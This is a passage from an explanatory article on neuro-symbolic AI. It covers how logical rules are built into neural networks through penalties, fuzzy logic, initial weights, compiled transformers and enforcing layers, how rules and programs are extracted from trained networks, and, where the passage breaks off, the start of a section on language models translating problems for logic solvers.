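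Training then changes each probability according to how much the loss depends on it. When the answer is "go", the slope of the loss is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for "red light" and 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 for "pedestrian", so training pushes "red light" down eight times as hard. This is reasonable, because the network gave "red light" a much higher probability. When the answer is "stop", training pushes "red light" up eight times as hard as "pedestrian", even if the picture shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. The penalty strengthens whichever concept already has the higher probability, which is one way to get the reasoning shortcuts that Marconato and colleagues describe.

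Penalties can make networks much more accurate when labels are scarce, because unlabelled examples can still train a network to follow a rule. Xu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits using only 100 labelled images, plus unlabelled ones and the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. When the whole training set was labelled, the rule made no real difference, since the network's outputs already satisfied it.

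Logic Tensor Networks also turn rules into something that training can improve, but they use degrees of truth instead of true and false. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez proposed the approach in 2016, and *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) describes it in full. The method represents each object as a list or array of numbers, and each property, such as "is a pedestrian", as a function that returns a number from 0 to 1. This function is usually a neural network. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) explains that the method computes "not" by subtracting the degree of truth from 1.

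Developers have several options for "and" and "or". *LTNtorch* (2024), a software library for building these networks, offers three standard kinds of fuzzy logic. They give different results for the driving rule:

| Fuzzy logic | "A or B" | Pedestrian 0.2, red light 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | A + B − A × B | 0.92 |
| Gödel | The larger of A and B | 0.9 |
| Łukasiewicz | A + B, up to a maximum of 1 | 1 |

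In this case, the product version matches the probability in the semantic loss. The Gödel version depends only on "red light", so training would not change "pedestrian". Under the Łukasiewicz version, "pedestrian or red light" is already completely true, so training would change neither.

"For all" also becomes a kind of average. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), whose examples include loan applications, uses

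for all = 1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

where uᵢ is the degree of truth for case i and p sets the strictness. If a rule is true to degree 0.9 for two images and 0.3 for a third, then "the rule holds for all images" has a truth value of 0.7 with p = 1 and about 0.59 with p = 2. It falls towards 0.3, the worst case, as p increases. A fairly high score can therefore hide an image that clearly breaks the rule.

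Another drawback of fuzzy logic is that the wording of a rule can change its value. In product logic, if "red light" has a value of 0.9, "red light and red light" has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Semantic loss gives the same result for any two formulas that mean the same thing. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of the one-digit rule. One always had a value of exactly 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so the network could not learn anything from either.

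When a network is trained with a penalty for breaking a rule, the rule remains only in the training code, so a trace of one decision won't contain it. An engineer who changes the rule has to retrain the network. Logic Tensor Networks keep a little more of the symbolic structure, because each property still has its own named function. A developer can compute the degree of truth of any formula on any set of examples, including formulas not used in training. This measures how well the network follows a rule on those examples, but doesn't guarantee that it will follow the rule on others.

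### Rules as starting weights

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik took a more direct approach in the early 1990s with KBANN, short for knowledge-based artificial neural networks. They turned each rule into a unit of the network before any training. Each condition gets a weight of 4, or −4 if the rule says "not". The unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold, and passes the result through a function σ that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a rule that joins its conditions with "or", the threshold is 2. The driving rule becomes

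stop = σ(4 × pedestrian + 4 × red light − 2)

The output is σ(−2) ≈ 0.12 with neither a pedestrian nor a red light, σ(2) ≈ 0.88 with one of them, and σ(6) ≈ 0.998 with both. For a rule that joins its conditions with "and", the threshold is 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of conditions without a "not". So "proceed if there is an emergency and no pedestrian" has weights of 4 and −4 and a threshold of 2, and its output is high only when there is an emergency and no pedestrian.

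At this stage the network is as readable as any other localist network. But experts' rules are usually incomplete, so KBANN also connects each unit to other inputs with weights close to zero, then trains the whole network on examples. A near-zero weight from "wet road" to "stop" has almost no effect at first, but training can strengthen it if wet roads matter.

Training can also change the original rule. Suppose almost every pedestrian in the training images is crossing at a red light, so the network can do well with only a small weight for "pedestrian". The weights might end up as 1.2 for "pedestrian", 5.1 for "red light" and 2.6 for "wet road", with a threshold of 2.5. A pedestrian on a dry road with no red light now gives σ(−1.3) ≈ 0.21, and the car drives on. A wet, empty road with no red light gives σ(0.1) ≈ 0.52, and the car stops. The unit is still called "stop" and still has a weight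 for pedestrians, but it no longer follows the original rule.

Units in the middle of the network are even less likely to keep their original meanings. For example, a unit called "hazard" might start out meaning "pedestrian or cyclist" and feed into "stop". The training images have labels for "stop" but not for "hazard", so training adjusts "hazard" in whatever way improves the stopping decisions. If the unit starts to respond to the brake lights of the car in front, there is no "hazard" label to correct it, and it will still be called "hazard".

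A trained KBANN network is therefore easier to inspect than an ordinary one, but only if the inspector ignores the old rules and looks at the new weights. This is simple for a unit with three inputs, as the example shows, but not for one with fifty inputs of unequal weight, and Towell and Shavlik went on to develop ways of extracting revised rules. A solver could check the original rules in full, but the result would no longer apply to the network. An engineer can still edit a weight by hand and work out the effect on that unit, but the effects on the units that depend on it are harder to work out.

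### Programs compiled into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, without any training. The program must be written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. One kind of operation changes each item in a sequence separately, as feed-forward layers do, and the other selects some items and averages them, as attention does.

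Their main example computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx" the program works in two steps:

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler lays the program out as a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It translates each operation into its own block of weights, using a library of hand-built blocks, and assigns the blocks to layers so that each result is ready before another block needs it. Finally, it reserves separate directions in the network's embeddings for each variable and assembles the weights. In this example, each embedding has 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one holds the answer to "is it an x?" and one holds the fraction.

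A compiled network is transparent in all four senses. A person can read the program, trace a result by looking up one number per variable, prove things about the program, or change a line and compile again. The proofs need some care, because certain blocks only approximate arithmetic on continuous numbers. But the network is readable only because somebody already had the program, and that person could have run it without a network. Lindner and colleagues propose compiled networks as test cases for interpretability tools, not as a way to build useful systems. Researchers can run a tool on a compiled network and compare its explanation with the real program.

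Compiled networks are also wasteful, because each variable has its own directions even when the network isn't using them. Lindner and colleagues compressed some by learning a projection from the original embeddings to shorter ones. They froze all the other weights and trained the projection so that the smaller network would match the original at each layer and in its outputs. The compressed networks dropped unneeded variables and stored the less important ones in superposition, where several variables share overlapping directions.

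Compression makes a network's variables harder to read. Three variables can't all have perpendicular directions in a plane, but their directions can be 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two unit directions is −0.5. If A is 1, B is 0.4 and C is 0, someone who reads the network along A's direction finds 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is a mixture of A and B. The network can tolerate such errors if A and B are rarely active together. Someone who has the program and the projection still knows roughly where to look for each variable, but someone who has only the compressed weights faces the usual problem of mechanistic interpretability.

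### Do the rules hold after training?

A company may not mind that nobody can find a rule in its network, as long as the network obeys it. In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) measured how often networks obey their rules. For each task, they compared the same underlying network trained without the rule, trained with a penalty for breaking it, and given an extra final layer that enforces it.

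The first task was to find the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with a third of its connections missing. The second was to predict how a person would rank four types of sushi, given their ranking of six others. The third was to mark the easiest route across a map from the computer game Warcraft II, divided into 12 × 12 squares. An output broke the rule if it wasn't a connected path or, in the sushi task, a proper ranking.

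| Share of test outputs that broke the rule | Grid paths | Sushi rankings | Warcraft routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 93.0% | 97.3% | 43.1% |
| Semantic loss | 24.8% | 30.2% | 38.8% |
| Semantic loss with an entropy term | 8.4% | 4.0% | – |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty helped much more on the two small tasks than on the Warcraft maps, where it made hardly any difference. Its effect is hard to predict from one study to the next. In their original paper, Xu and colleagues reported violation rates of 30.1% for the grid paths and 44.7% for the rankings with the same penalty, compared with 24.8% and 30.2% here. The entropy term, which pushes the network towards more confident outputs, reduced the rates further but not to zero.

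Enforcing the rule also made the networks more accurate. On the Warcraft maps, the network with the enforcing layer found the exact best route 78.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% with the penalty and 55.0% with no rule. It got slightly fewer individual squares right, 96.3% compared with 97.7% for the other two, because a valid route that differs from the best one gets many squares wrong.

### Encouraging and enforcing

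A penalty and an enforcing layer can start from the same calculation. Suppose that the driving network also has its own output for "stop", and that for one image it gives 0.2 for "pedestrian", 0.9 for "red light" and only 0.3 for "stop". Rounded off, these say that there is a red light and that the car should go, which breaks the rule. There are eight combinations of the three variables, and four of them obey the rule:

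| Pedestrian | Red light | Action | Network's probability | After the layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | stop | 0.054 | 0.16 |
| no | yes | stop | 0.216 | 0.65 |
| yes | no | stop | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| no | no | go | 0.056 | 0.17 |

The four probabilities add up to 0.332. The semantic loss is −ln 0.332 ≈ 1.10, and training would change the weights to raise this total. However, training also has to reduce the ordinary loss, so some violations may remain if allowing them improves the fit elsewhere. After training, the system no longer calculates the total, so if a new image produces the same outputs, the car goes through the red light.

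A Semantic Probabilistic Layer does the calculation every time the network runs. Ahmed and colleagues write it as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

where q is the network's probability for the combination of outputs y given the input x, c is 1 if the combination obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the total over all combinations that obey it. The layer sets the four forbidden combinations to zero and divides the rest by 0.332. "Stop" now has a probability of 0.83, and no weights or inputs can produce an output that breaks the rule.

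Such an output can still be wrong. If the network had given "stop" a probability of only 0.02, the most likely permitted combination would be the last row, with no pedestrian, no red light and "go". The layer would have made the outputs consistent by rejecting a red light to which the network had given a probability of 90%. A safer design would always compute the action from the concepts instead of having a separate "stop" output.

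This problem is easier to see in *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026), a newer method that handles the variables one at a time, in an order the developer chooses. If the network's most probable value for a variable is compatible with the values already settled, the layer keeps it. Otherwise, the layer adjusts the probabilities just enough to make a permitted value the most probable. If the developer lists "pedestrian" and "red light" before "stop", the layer keeps "red light" and raises "stop" from 0.3 to just over 0.5. If the developer lists "stop" first, the layer keeps "go" and changes "red light" to "no red light". Both orders satisfy the rule on every image.

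Konathala and colleagues ran an experiment that bears directly on whether a network absorbs a rule. They trained a network with the CASPER layer, then removed the layer and tested the network without it. On the 12 × 12 Warcraft maps, 60.5% of its routes were valid, compared with 62.5% for a network that had never had the layer. With the layer kept on, every route was valid, and the same was true when they added the layer to a network trained without it. So practically all of the obedience to the rule came from the layer. This doesn't show that networks never absorb rules, because training puts little pressure on a network to learn a rule when a layer corrects its mistakes. But a developer who trains with such a layer and then removes it to save time should expect the network to stop following the rule reliably.

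An enforcing layer keeps much of the transparency that a penalty loses. People can read the rule, compare the network's outputs before and after the layer, and rely on a proof that the final outputs obey the rule. They can also change the rule without retraining the network, since CASPER works on a network trained without the rule. The method is only partly lowering, because the rule remains a separate component. The proof applies to the outputs labelled "pedestrian" and "red light", but it doesn't show that those outputs respond to actual pedestrians and red lights.

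### The cost of enforcement

To enforce a rule exactly, the system needs to know which combinations of outputs satisfy it, and the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no variable. Ahmed and colleagues avoid listing them by compiling the rule into a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that computes the total over all of them in one pass. Each pass takes time proportional to the circuit's size, which Marra and colleagues note can grow exponentially with the size of the rule. They also note that computing such totals exactly is #P-hard, a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Semantic loss has the same difficulty, but only during training.

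Konathala and colleagues also compile the rule in advance, which takes time exponential in the number of variables that constrain one another, but each run afterwards takes little computation. They tested several methods with a limit of five seconds per training example. On 30 × 30 Warcraft maps, every earlier method with a guarantee ran out of time. Approximate methods that finished produced valid routes less than 7% of the time, about the same as a network with no rule, while CASPER's routes were always valid. Semantic Probabilistic Layers ran out of time even on the 12 × 12 maps, which they had handled in Ahmed and colleagues' own experiments. The two teams described a valid route differently in logic. Konathala and colleagues' step-by-step description also allows routes to cross themselves, and they removed any loops before scoring. The way a rule is written can therefore affect whether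 a method finishes in time.

A valid output can still be a poor one. Only 12.1% of CASPER's routes on the large maps were optimal, though this was more than twice the plain network's 5.1%. In a separate sudoku test, where the layer stopped digits from repeating in each row, column and box, the network completed 66% of boards correctly, compared with 25% for the best approximate method. When adding two handwritten 100-digit numbers, CASPER was right 13.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% for an approximate method with no guarantee, because that method had a hand-designed procedure for carrying digits.

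## How are rules and programs read out of a trained network?

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb compare putting knowledge into a network with compiling a program, and extracting it with decompiling one. The comparison flatters extraction a little. People expect a decompiled program to do exactly what the original did, whereas most extracted rules agree with the network on most inputs. Researchers have come close to true decompilation only for small networks trained on simple tasks.

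### Opening the network or questioning it

In a 1995 survey, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle sorted extraction methods by whether they use the network's internal structure. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) summarises the scheme. Decompositional methods derive rules for separate parts of the network. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and describe its outputs in terms of its inputs. Eclectic methods combine the two.

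A pedagogical method works on any model that can be queried, but it describes only behaviour. Suppose a network uses a number's last digit to decide whether it is even, and a program fitted to the network's answers divides the number by two and checks the remainder. The program has 100% fidelity but does not faithfully explain the network, because the network never divides. A decompositional method starts from the network's computation, though it usually simplifies it.

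The survey also proposed judging extracted rules by their fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility, and *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* counts this among the most influential proposals of the period. Fidelity measures how often the rules give the same answer as the network, while accuracy measures how often they give the correct answer. For example, if a network and a rule set each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right but make their mistakes on different questions, they disagree on 20% of the questions.

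### Translating a unit into a rule

Suppose a driving network has a unit that slows the car based on four yes-or-no inputs. Their weights are 2.1 for "children nearby", 1.9 for "parked cars", 2.0 for "poor light" and 1.5 for "wet road". The unit switches on when the weights of the active inputs add up to more than 3.55.

The obvious way to translate the unit is to go through the subsets of its weights and write a rule for each subset that is enough to switch the unit on. The tutorial *Understanding the data* describes an early algorithm of this type, called SUBSET. Here it would find four minimal combinations: children and parked cars; children and poor light; parked cars and poor light; and children and a wet road. These four rules reproduce the unit exactly, but the list can be much longer for other units. A unit that needs any ten of twenty equally weighted inputs would require 184,756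 rules.

Towell and Shavlik, who developed KBANN, avoided this with rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions". Their method groups similar weights and replaces each weight with its group's average. In the example, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 all become 2.0, and 1.5 stays in a group of its own. Two inputs from the large group now give 4.0, which is over the threshold. One of them plus "wet road" gives 3.5, which isn't. So "wet road" can no longer change the result, and the method drops it. The rule becomes

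slow down if at least 2 of (children nearby, parked cars, poor light)

With no input or only one, the unit and the rule both stay off. With three or four, both switch on. The six pairs are the interesting cases:

| Active inputs | Sum of original weights | Unit | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| children, parked cars | 4.0 | on | on |
| children, poor light | 4.1 | on | on |
| parked cars, poor light | 3.9 | on | on |
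| children, wet road | 3.6 | on | off |
| parked cars, wet road | 3.4 | off | off |
| poor light, wet road | 3.5 | off | off |

The rule is wrong about one of the 16 possible inputs, so its fidelity is 15/16, or about 94%, if all inputs are equally common. Averaging caused the error by lowering the weight for children by 0.1. The full method also retrains the thresholds after averaging, which can fix some of these errors, but then the rules describe a slightly different network from the original.

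This approach suits KBANN networks particularly well because their weights start in distinct groups, which may still be recognisable after training. The weights of other networks may not form groups.

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) reported that their rules closely matched the networks' accuracy, did better than rules refined without a network, and were "human comprehensible". They had earlier found much the same on molecular biology problems in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*. Matching accuracy is weaker evidence than high fidelity, for the reason above. The rules also keep the units' original names, even if the meaning of a unit such as "hazard" has drifted during training.

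### Growing a tree from a network's answers

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* takes the black-box approach. Its algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree that imitates the network. Each branching point tests a condition on the input, which can be of the "at least M of N" kind, and each leaf gives an answer.

An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as the tree gets deeper, because each question divides the remaining examples. After "children nearby?" and "poor light?", only a dozen of the original images might be left on one branch. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that fit the branch and using the network to label them. The network can label any number of inputs, so TREPAN has plenty of examples for choosing each split.

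TREPAN also chooses where to grow the tree next. It gives each leaf a priority of

share of inputs that reach the leaf × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)

If 40% of inputs reach a leaf and its fidelity is 95%, the leaf scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If 10% of inputs reach another leaf and its fidelity is 60%, that leaf scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so TREPAN splits it first. This order efficiently raises average fidelity, and it lets the user stop while the tree is still readable. But it neglects rare situations, because a leaf that one input in a thousand reaches scores at most 0.001, even if the tree is wrong about all of those inputs.

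Craven and Shavlik report high fidelity from trees that people could still understand. The approach depends on inputs that already have readable names, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. A tree based on the brightness of individual pixels would be useless to a reader, however well it matched the network. The made-up inputs are also a problem for images. A program that picks pixel values more or less independently produces noise, and a network's answers on noise are weak evidence of how it handles photographs.

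### Logic programs from image classifiers

NeSyFOLD names the inputs inside the network. Padalkar and colleagues started with VGG16, a widely used image network made of layers of filters that each respond to a visual pattern. They kept everything up to the last layer of filters and replaced the rest with rules.

One method converts each filter's response to an image into a yes or a no. It measures the filter's response to every training image and sets a threshold at 0.6 times the average response plus 0.7 times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the responses vary. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 4, any response over 8.8 counts as "yes". A rule-learning program called FOLD-SE-M then searches for short rules that predict the image's class from these yes-or-no values. The rules can have exceptions, as in "a bird flies unless it is a penguin".

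At this point a rule might refer to "filter 54". Another program replaces the number with a word by taking the ten images that activate the filter most strongly and checking which labelled objects overlap with the regions that activate it. Filter 54 might become "bathtub", and a rule might classify a room as a bathroom if it has a bathtub and no bed, unless an exception applies.

Padalkar and colleagues call this method decompositional, though it learns rules from the filters' activity and doesn't translate any weights. They tried it on photographs of rooms and German traffic signs, and on networks trained to use only a few filters for each class (here "sparse training"):

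| Images | Network's accuracy | Fidelity of rules | Conditions in rules | Fidelity with sparse training | Conditions with sparse training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 93% | 28 | 93% | 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 85% | 49 | 87% | 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 67% | 131 | 70% | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 46% | 131 | 49% | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 418 | 85% | 99 |

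For two kinds of room, the rules are a reasonable summary of the network. For ten kinds, they disagree with it on more than half the images, so they are not a sound explanation of what it does. Padalkar and colleagues blame the conversion to yes and no, which discards more information as the filters cover more classes. The rules did better on traffic signs than on the ten kinds of room, even though there were far more classes of sign, probably because signs have clear edges.

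Converting to discrete values causes trouble elsewhere too. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) reports an experiment in which several systems learned rules about 3 × 3 boards, with handwritten digits standing for X, O and blank squares. One system, DLN, failed once its learned formulas had to work with plain true and false, although its accuracy before this step would have led a researcher to think the formulas were sound.

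The test of NeSyFOLD's filter labels was lenient. A filter's label can name several objects, such as "cabinets, door", and Padalkar and colleagues counted the label as correct for an image if any of those objects was visible in the region that activated the filter. Longer labels therefore scored better, although they are less informative.

### Training the network to suit the rules

Vision transformers are harder to treat this way, because they have no filters that each look for one local pattern. *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) describes NeSyViT, a system that replaces the final classifier of ViT-Base with a layer of 128 units. The training objective pushes each unit's output towards 0 or 1, keeps most units off for any one image, and makes images of the same class produce similar patterns. FOLD-SE-M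 then learns rules from these patterns.

These rules are the system's actual classifier, so there is no separate network whose behavior they could get wrong, and Padalkar and Gupta give no fidelity figures. Accuracy averaged 98%, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ViT-Base. On the ten kinds of room, it was 94% compared with 76%. However, the ordinary network was trained without the new objective, which may explain the improvement. The rules were also short, with an average of about 12 conditions.

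Three rules were enough to tell bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens apart with 99% accuracy. The program tries them in order:

1. The room is a bedroom if "bed" is on.
2. Otherwise, it is a bathroom if "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" is off.
3. Otherwise, it is a kitchen if "refrigerator" is on.

The logic is easy to follow, but Padalkar and Gupta found that only the "bed" unit had a clear meaning. The other two responded to mixtures of things, so two of the three rules use words that don't describe what the units detect.

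The rules may also explain less than they appear to, because they use roughly one unit per class. NeSyViT used two units for two classes, three for three, five for five and 44 for the 43 traffic signs. The "bed" unit may therefore be a "bedroom" unit. The rule would then amount to "it is a bedroom if the network has decided that it is a bedroom", and would not explain how the network reached that decision.

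### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, as a memory of what it has read. If the hidden state takes only a few distinct values, the network is equivalent to a finite state machine, or automaton, which is a set of states and a table of moves between them.

A network that reports whether it has seen an odd number of 1s might have a hidden state that is a single number, always close to −0.9 or 0.8. A researcher can run the network on many sequences, group the values into two clusters and call them "even" and "odd". The recorded moves between clusters then give the complete finite-state machine. After a 0 the network stays in the same cluster, and after a 1 it switches to the other. If the values always stay in the clusters, these moves describe the network on sequences of any length.

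*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that automatically turns such a network into a Python program. For each task, MIPS searches for the smallest network that performs perfectly, simplifies its weights, converts its hidden states into bits or whole numbers, and looks for short formulas that reproduce the table of moves.

MIPS converts the hidden state's values to whole numbers by finding a common spacing between them. If the values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values can be written as 1.5 × k + 0.2 with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS can then work with k instead of the decimals.

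In a network trained to add two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which correspond to two bits. From these, MIPS recovered the method children learn at school, which at each step adds two digits and the carry, writes down one digit and carries the other.

The networks were tiny. Sixteen of the 62 tasks needed only one number in the hidden state, and the most demanding needed 81. MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in the other 30 cases, MIPS failed to extract a perfectly accurate program from a network that worked.

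The MIPS paper gives two main reasons for the method's failures. Sometimes noise made a few whole numbers wrong in the table that MIPS built from the network, so no simple formula fitted it, although a person could often still see the pattern. In other cases the network had no discrete states to find. For example, networks that had to report which digit had occurred most often used continuously varying quantities, which MIPS could not turn into a finite table.

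A correct program can also be hard to read. For the task of adding the last five numbers, one version of the program starts with values such as 198, −11 and 483 and combines them in five obscure formulas. After MIPS simplified the network's weights, the program gave the same answers by storing the last five numbers and adding them up, a method that would help a person understand the task.

### Equations from a purpose-built transformer

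Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. It works best with a few variables, but the parts of an ordinary transformer pass each other long lists of numbers in which many variables overlap. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a transformer that avoids this problem. It stores each variable as a separate number, its attention can only copy a value from one position to another, and each small calculating unit typically receives just two numbers. Training starts with soft choices about which variable goes where and gradually hardens them.

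After training, a program checks whether each attention head follows one of two patterns, copying from a fixed distance back or picking the largest or smallest recent value. Symbolic regression then finds a formula for each calculating unit. For the task of reporting whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the raw result was a page of code full of coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.41. Algebra reduced it to

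y = a + b − 2ab

where a and b are the two bits. This gives 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They also came very close on five tasks that MIPS can't handle because they involve continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. Among the failures, accuracy was 99% for binary addition, 67% for division by three and 2% for the motion of a particle in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula language couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes.

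The design gives up some of a transformer's abilities in exchange for readability. A task that needs information from many positions at once may require more layers as the sequence gets longer. These results show how readable a network can be when it is built to be read, but they don't help someone read an ordinary network they already have.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) reversed what Tracr does. They turned the weights of small, ordinary GPT-2-type transformers, with one to four layers, into programs in a variant of the language RASP.

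The method first translates the network into a program. Every path that information can take through the network becomes a variable, and every weight matrix becomes an operation on words or positions, so a person can see what its rows and columns stand for. The translation is exact only if the steps that rescale the numbers between layers can be replaced by linear ones, which was nearly true for most of the networks that performed well.

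The exact program is far too long to read. A network with four layers and four heads per layer, trained to find the most frequent character in a text, became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues reduced it to three lines by removing every part that made little difference to the output and replacing complicated matrices with simple ones from a library. For "babcb", these lines compute the share of each letter so far (1/5 for "a", 3/5 for "b" and 1/5 for "c") and return the letter with the largest share. A network with one layer gave an equivalent program.

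Other programs were just as clear. To sort a list, the network finds the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. For brackets nested up to four deep, it compares the shares of opening and closing brackets and allows the text to end only when they are equal.

Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the short program matched the network's predictions at every position that mattered for at least 90% of inputs. They also tested whether each network could handle inputs up to three times as long as its training inputs.

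| Type of task | Handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Didn't handle longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

They interpret the zeros as a finding about the networks. A network that fails on longer inputs has probably learned a patchwork of shortcuts, so there is no short program to find. This is plausible, but it makes decompilation less useful as a safety check, because the networks that most need inspecting are the ones that rely on shortcuts, and the method returned nothing readable for those. The failure itself could serve as a warning, although the method also failed on five well-behaved networks.

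Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be reduced to a simple program, because its training data is so varied. But they expect that language models may contain readable programs for particular jobs. One of the programs they recovered copies text that has no repeated words by finding the previous occurrence of the current word and writing whatever came after it. Researchers had already found parts of real language models, called induction heads, that do this.

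### Features and circuits

The concept of an induction head comes from mechanistic interpretability, which also describes networks in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a direction in the network's embeddings that corresponds to one recognisable thing. Researchers often find features by training a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few directions from a long list. A circuit is a small part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour.

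Features can closely resemble the conditions of a rule. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, one feature responds to Michael Jordan and another to sport, and together they activate a feature for a discussion about basketball. A natural way to write this is "Michael Jordan and sport → basketball". *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses such rules, instead of lists of examples, to describe features in attention layers.

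But such a rule covers only one of the network's enormous number of connections. Other features may also activate or suppress "basketball". A sparse autoencoder leaves part of each embedding unexplained, and that part can affect the output too. So even a hundred good rules of this kind aren't enough to predict what the network will do with a new sentence. With a complete rule set, one can at least work out a prediction and check whether it is right.

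Circuits are similarly limited because researchers usually find them using sentences of a particular pattern and length, and Huang and colleagues point out that it is hard to generalise from these. In the copying task, the word to be copied might be anywhere, so a circuit would contain a connection to every position, while the program uses a single instruction, "find the previous occurrence", for texts of any length.

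Mechanistic work has an advantage over many rule sets because researchers test their account of the network by switching off a feature or replacing its value, then checking whether the output changes as expected. A tree from TREPAN can't be tested this way, because its branches don't correspond to anything inside the network. Huang and colleagues combine the two approaches by choosing which lines of the program to delete based on how the output changes without them.

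### Fidelity and rare inputs

Fidelity is an average, so it depends on how common each input is. In the driving example, the rule fails when children are nearby on a wet road with good light and no parked cars. If one image in a thousand shows this case, the rule's fidelity is 99.9% rather than 15/16, but the rule still gets the case wrong every time. A test on 1,000 random images would have about a 37% chance of including no such case.

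For one unit with four inputs, a solver can search for any input on which the unit and the rule differ, and it would quickly find "children nearby, wet road". The same search is usually impractical for an image network with millions of weights, so people tend to check the extracted program instead. Michaud and colleagues proved that their binary addition program is correct for numbers of any length, not only those in the test set. The proof covers only the program, so anyone who wants to rely on it should run the program instead of the network. This is sensible for addition but impossible for most tasks neural networks are used for.

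More than one set of symbols can agree perfectly with the same network. *Taxonomic Networks* (Wang, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) translates between a tree of concepts, each with a typical example, and a neural network of the same shape. Each tree gives exactly one network, but infinitely many sets of typical examples fit the same network, because it stores only the boundary between two concepts, and many different pairs of examples have the same boundary halfway between them. Wang and colleagues pick the pair that best fits the data, which is reasonable, but the network itself doesn't contain the typical examples that a user would then read.

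### Long rule sets and human readers

Adding rules can raise fidelity, but people won't read a list that is too long. Huang and colleagues produce a series of programs for each network, from short and rough to long and exact, and keep the shortest that reaches 90%. Shorter rules don't always mean lower fidelity. In NeSyFOLD, sparse training made the network simpler, which cut the rules for traffic signs from 418 conditions to 99 and raised average fidelity.

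Padalkar and colleagues defend long rule sets by pointing out that an expert can still trace a single prediction, and d'Avila Garcez and Lamb defend large knowledge bases in much the same way. Tracing one prediction doesn't help someone who wants to know what the system will do next or to find a bias that appears only when several rules are read together.

Both image systems use the number of conditions as a stand-in for readability. Padalkar and colleagues justify this with 2019 experiments in which Isaac Lage and others found that people had more difficulty interpreting larger rule sets. But a condition counts the same whether its name is clear, such as "bed", or muddled, such as "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range".

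*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, is the best-known test of whether readable models help people, and its results were discouraging. In its experiments, 3,800 participants used a model's estimates to judge apartment prices. The model was a formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the formula with its weights, while others saw only its estimates.

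People who saw the short formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they were no more likely to follow its advice when it was good. People who could see the model's internals were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

These participants saw the actual model, which was a simple sum. Reading rules extracted from a network is harder, because a strange prediction may come from a mistake by the network, a rule that misdescribes the network, or a condition with the wrong name.

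## What happens when a language model writes a problem in logic for a solver?

A developer can leave a network unexplained and have it translate each problem into logic for a solver to answer, instead of extracting rules from the network. Researchers call this translation formalization. The solver's deduction is fully visible, but much of the risk of error moves into the translation.

### The pipeline

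Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, describe a pipeline that many later systems follow:

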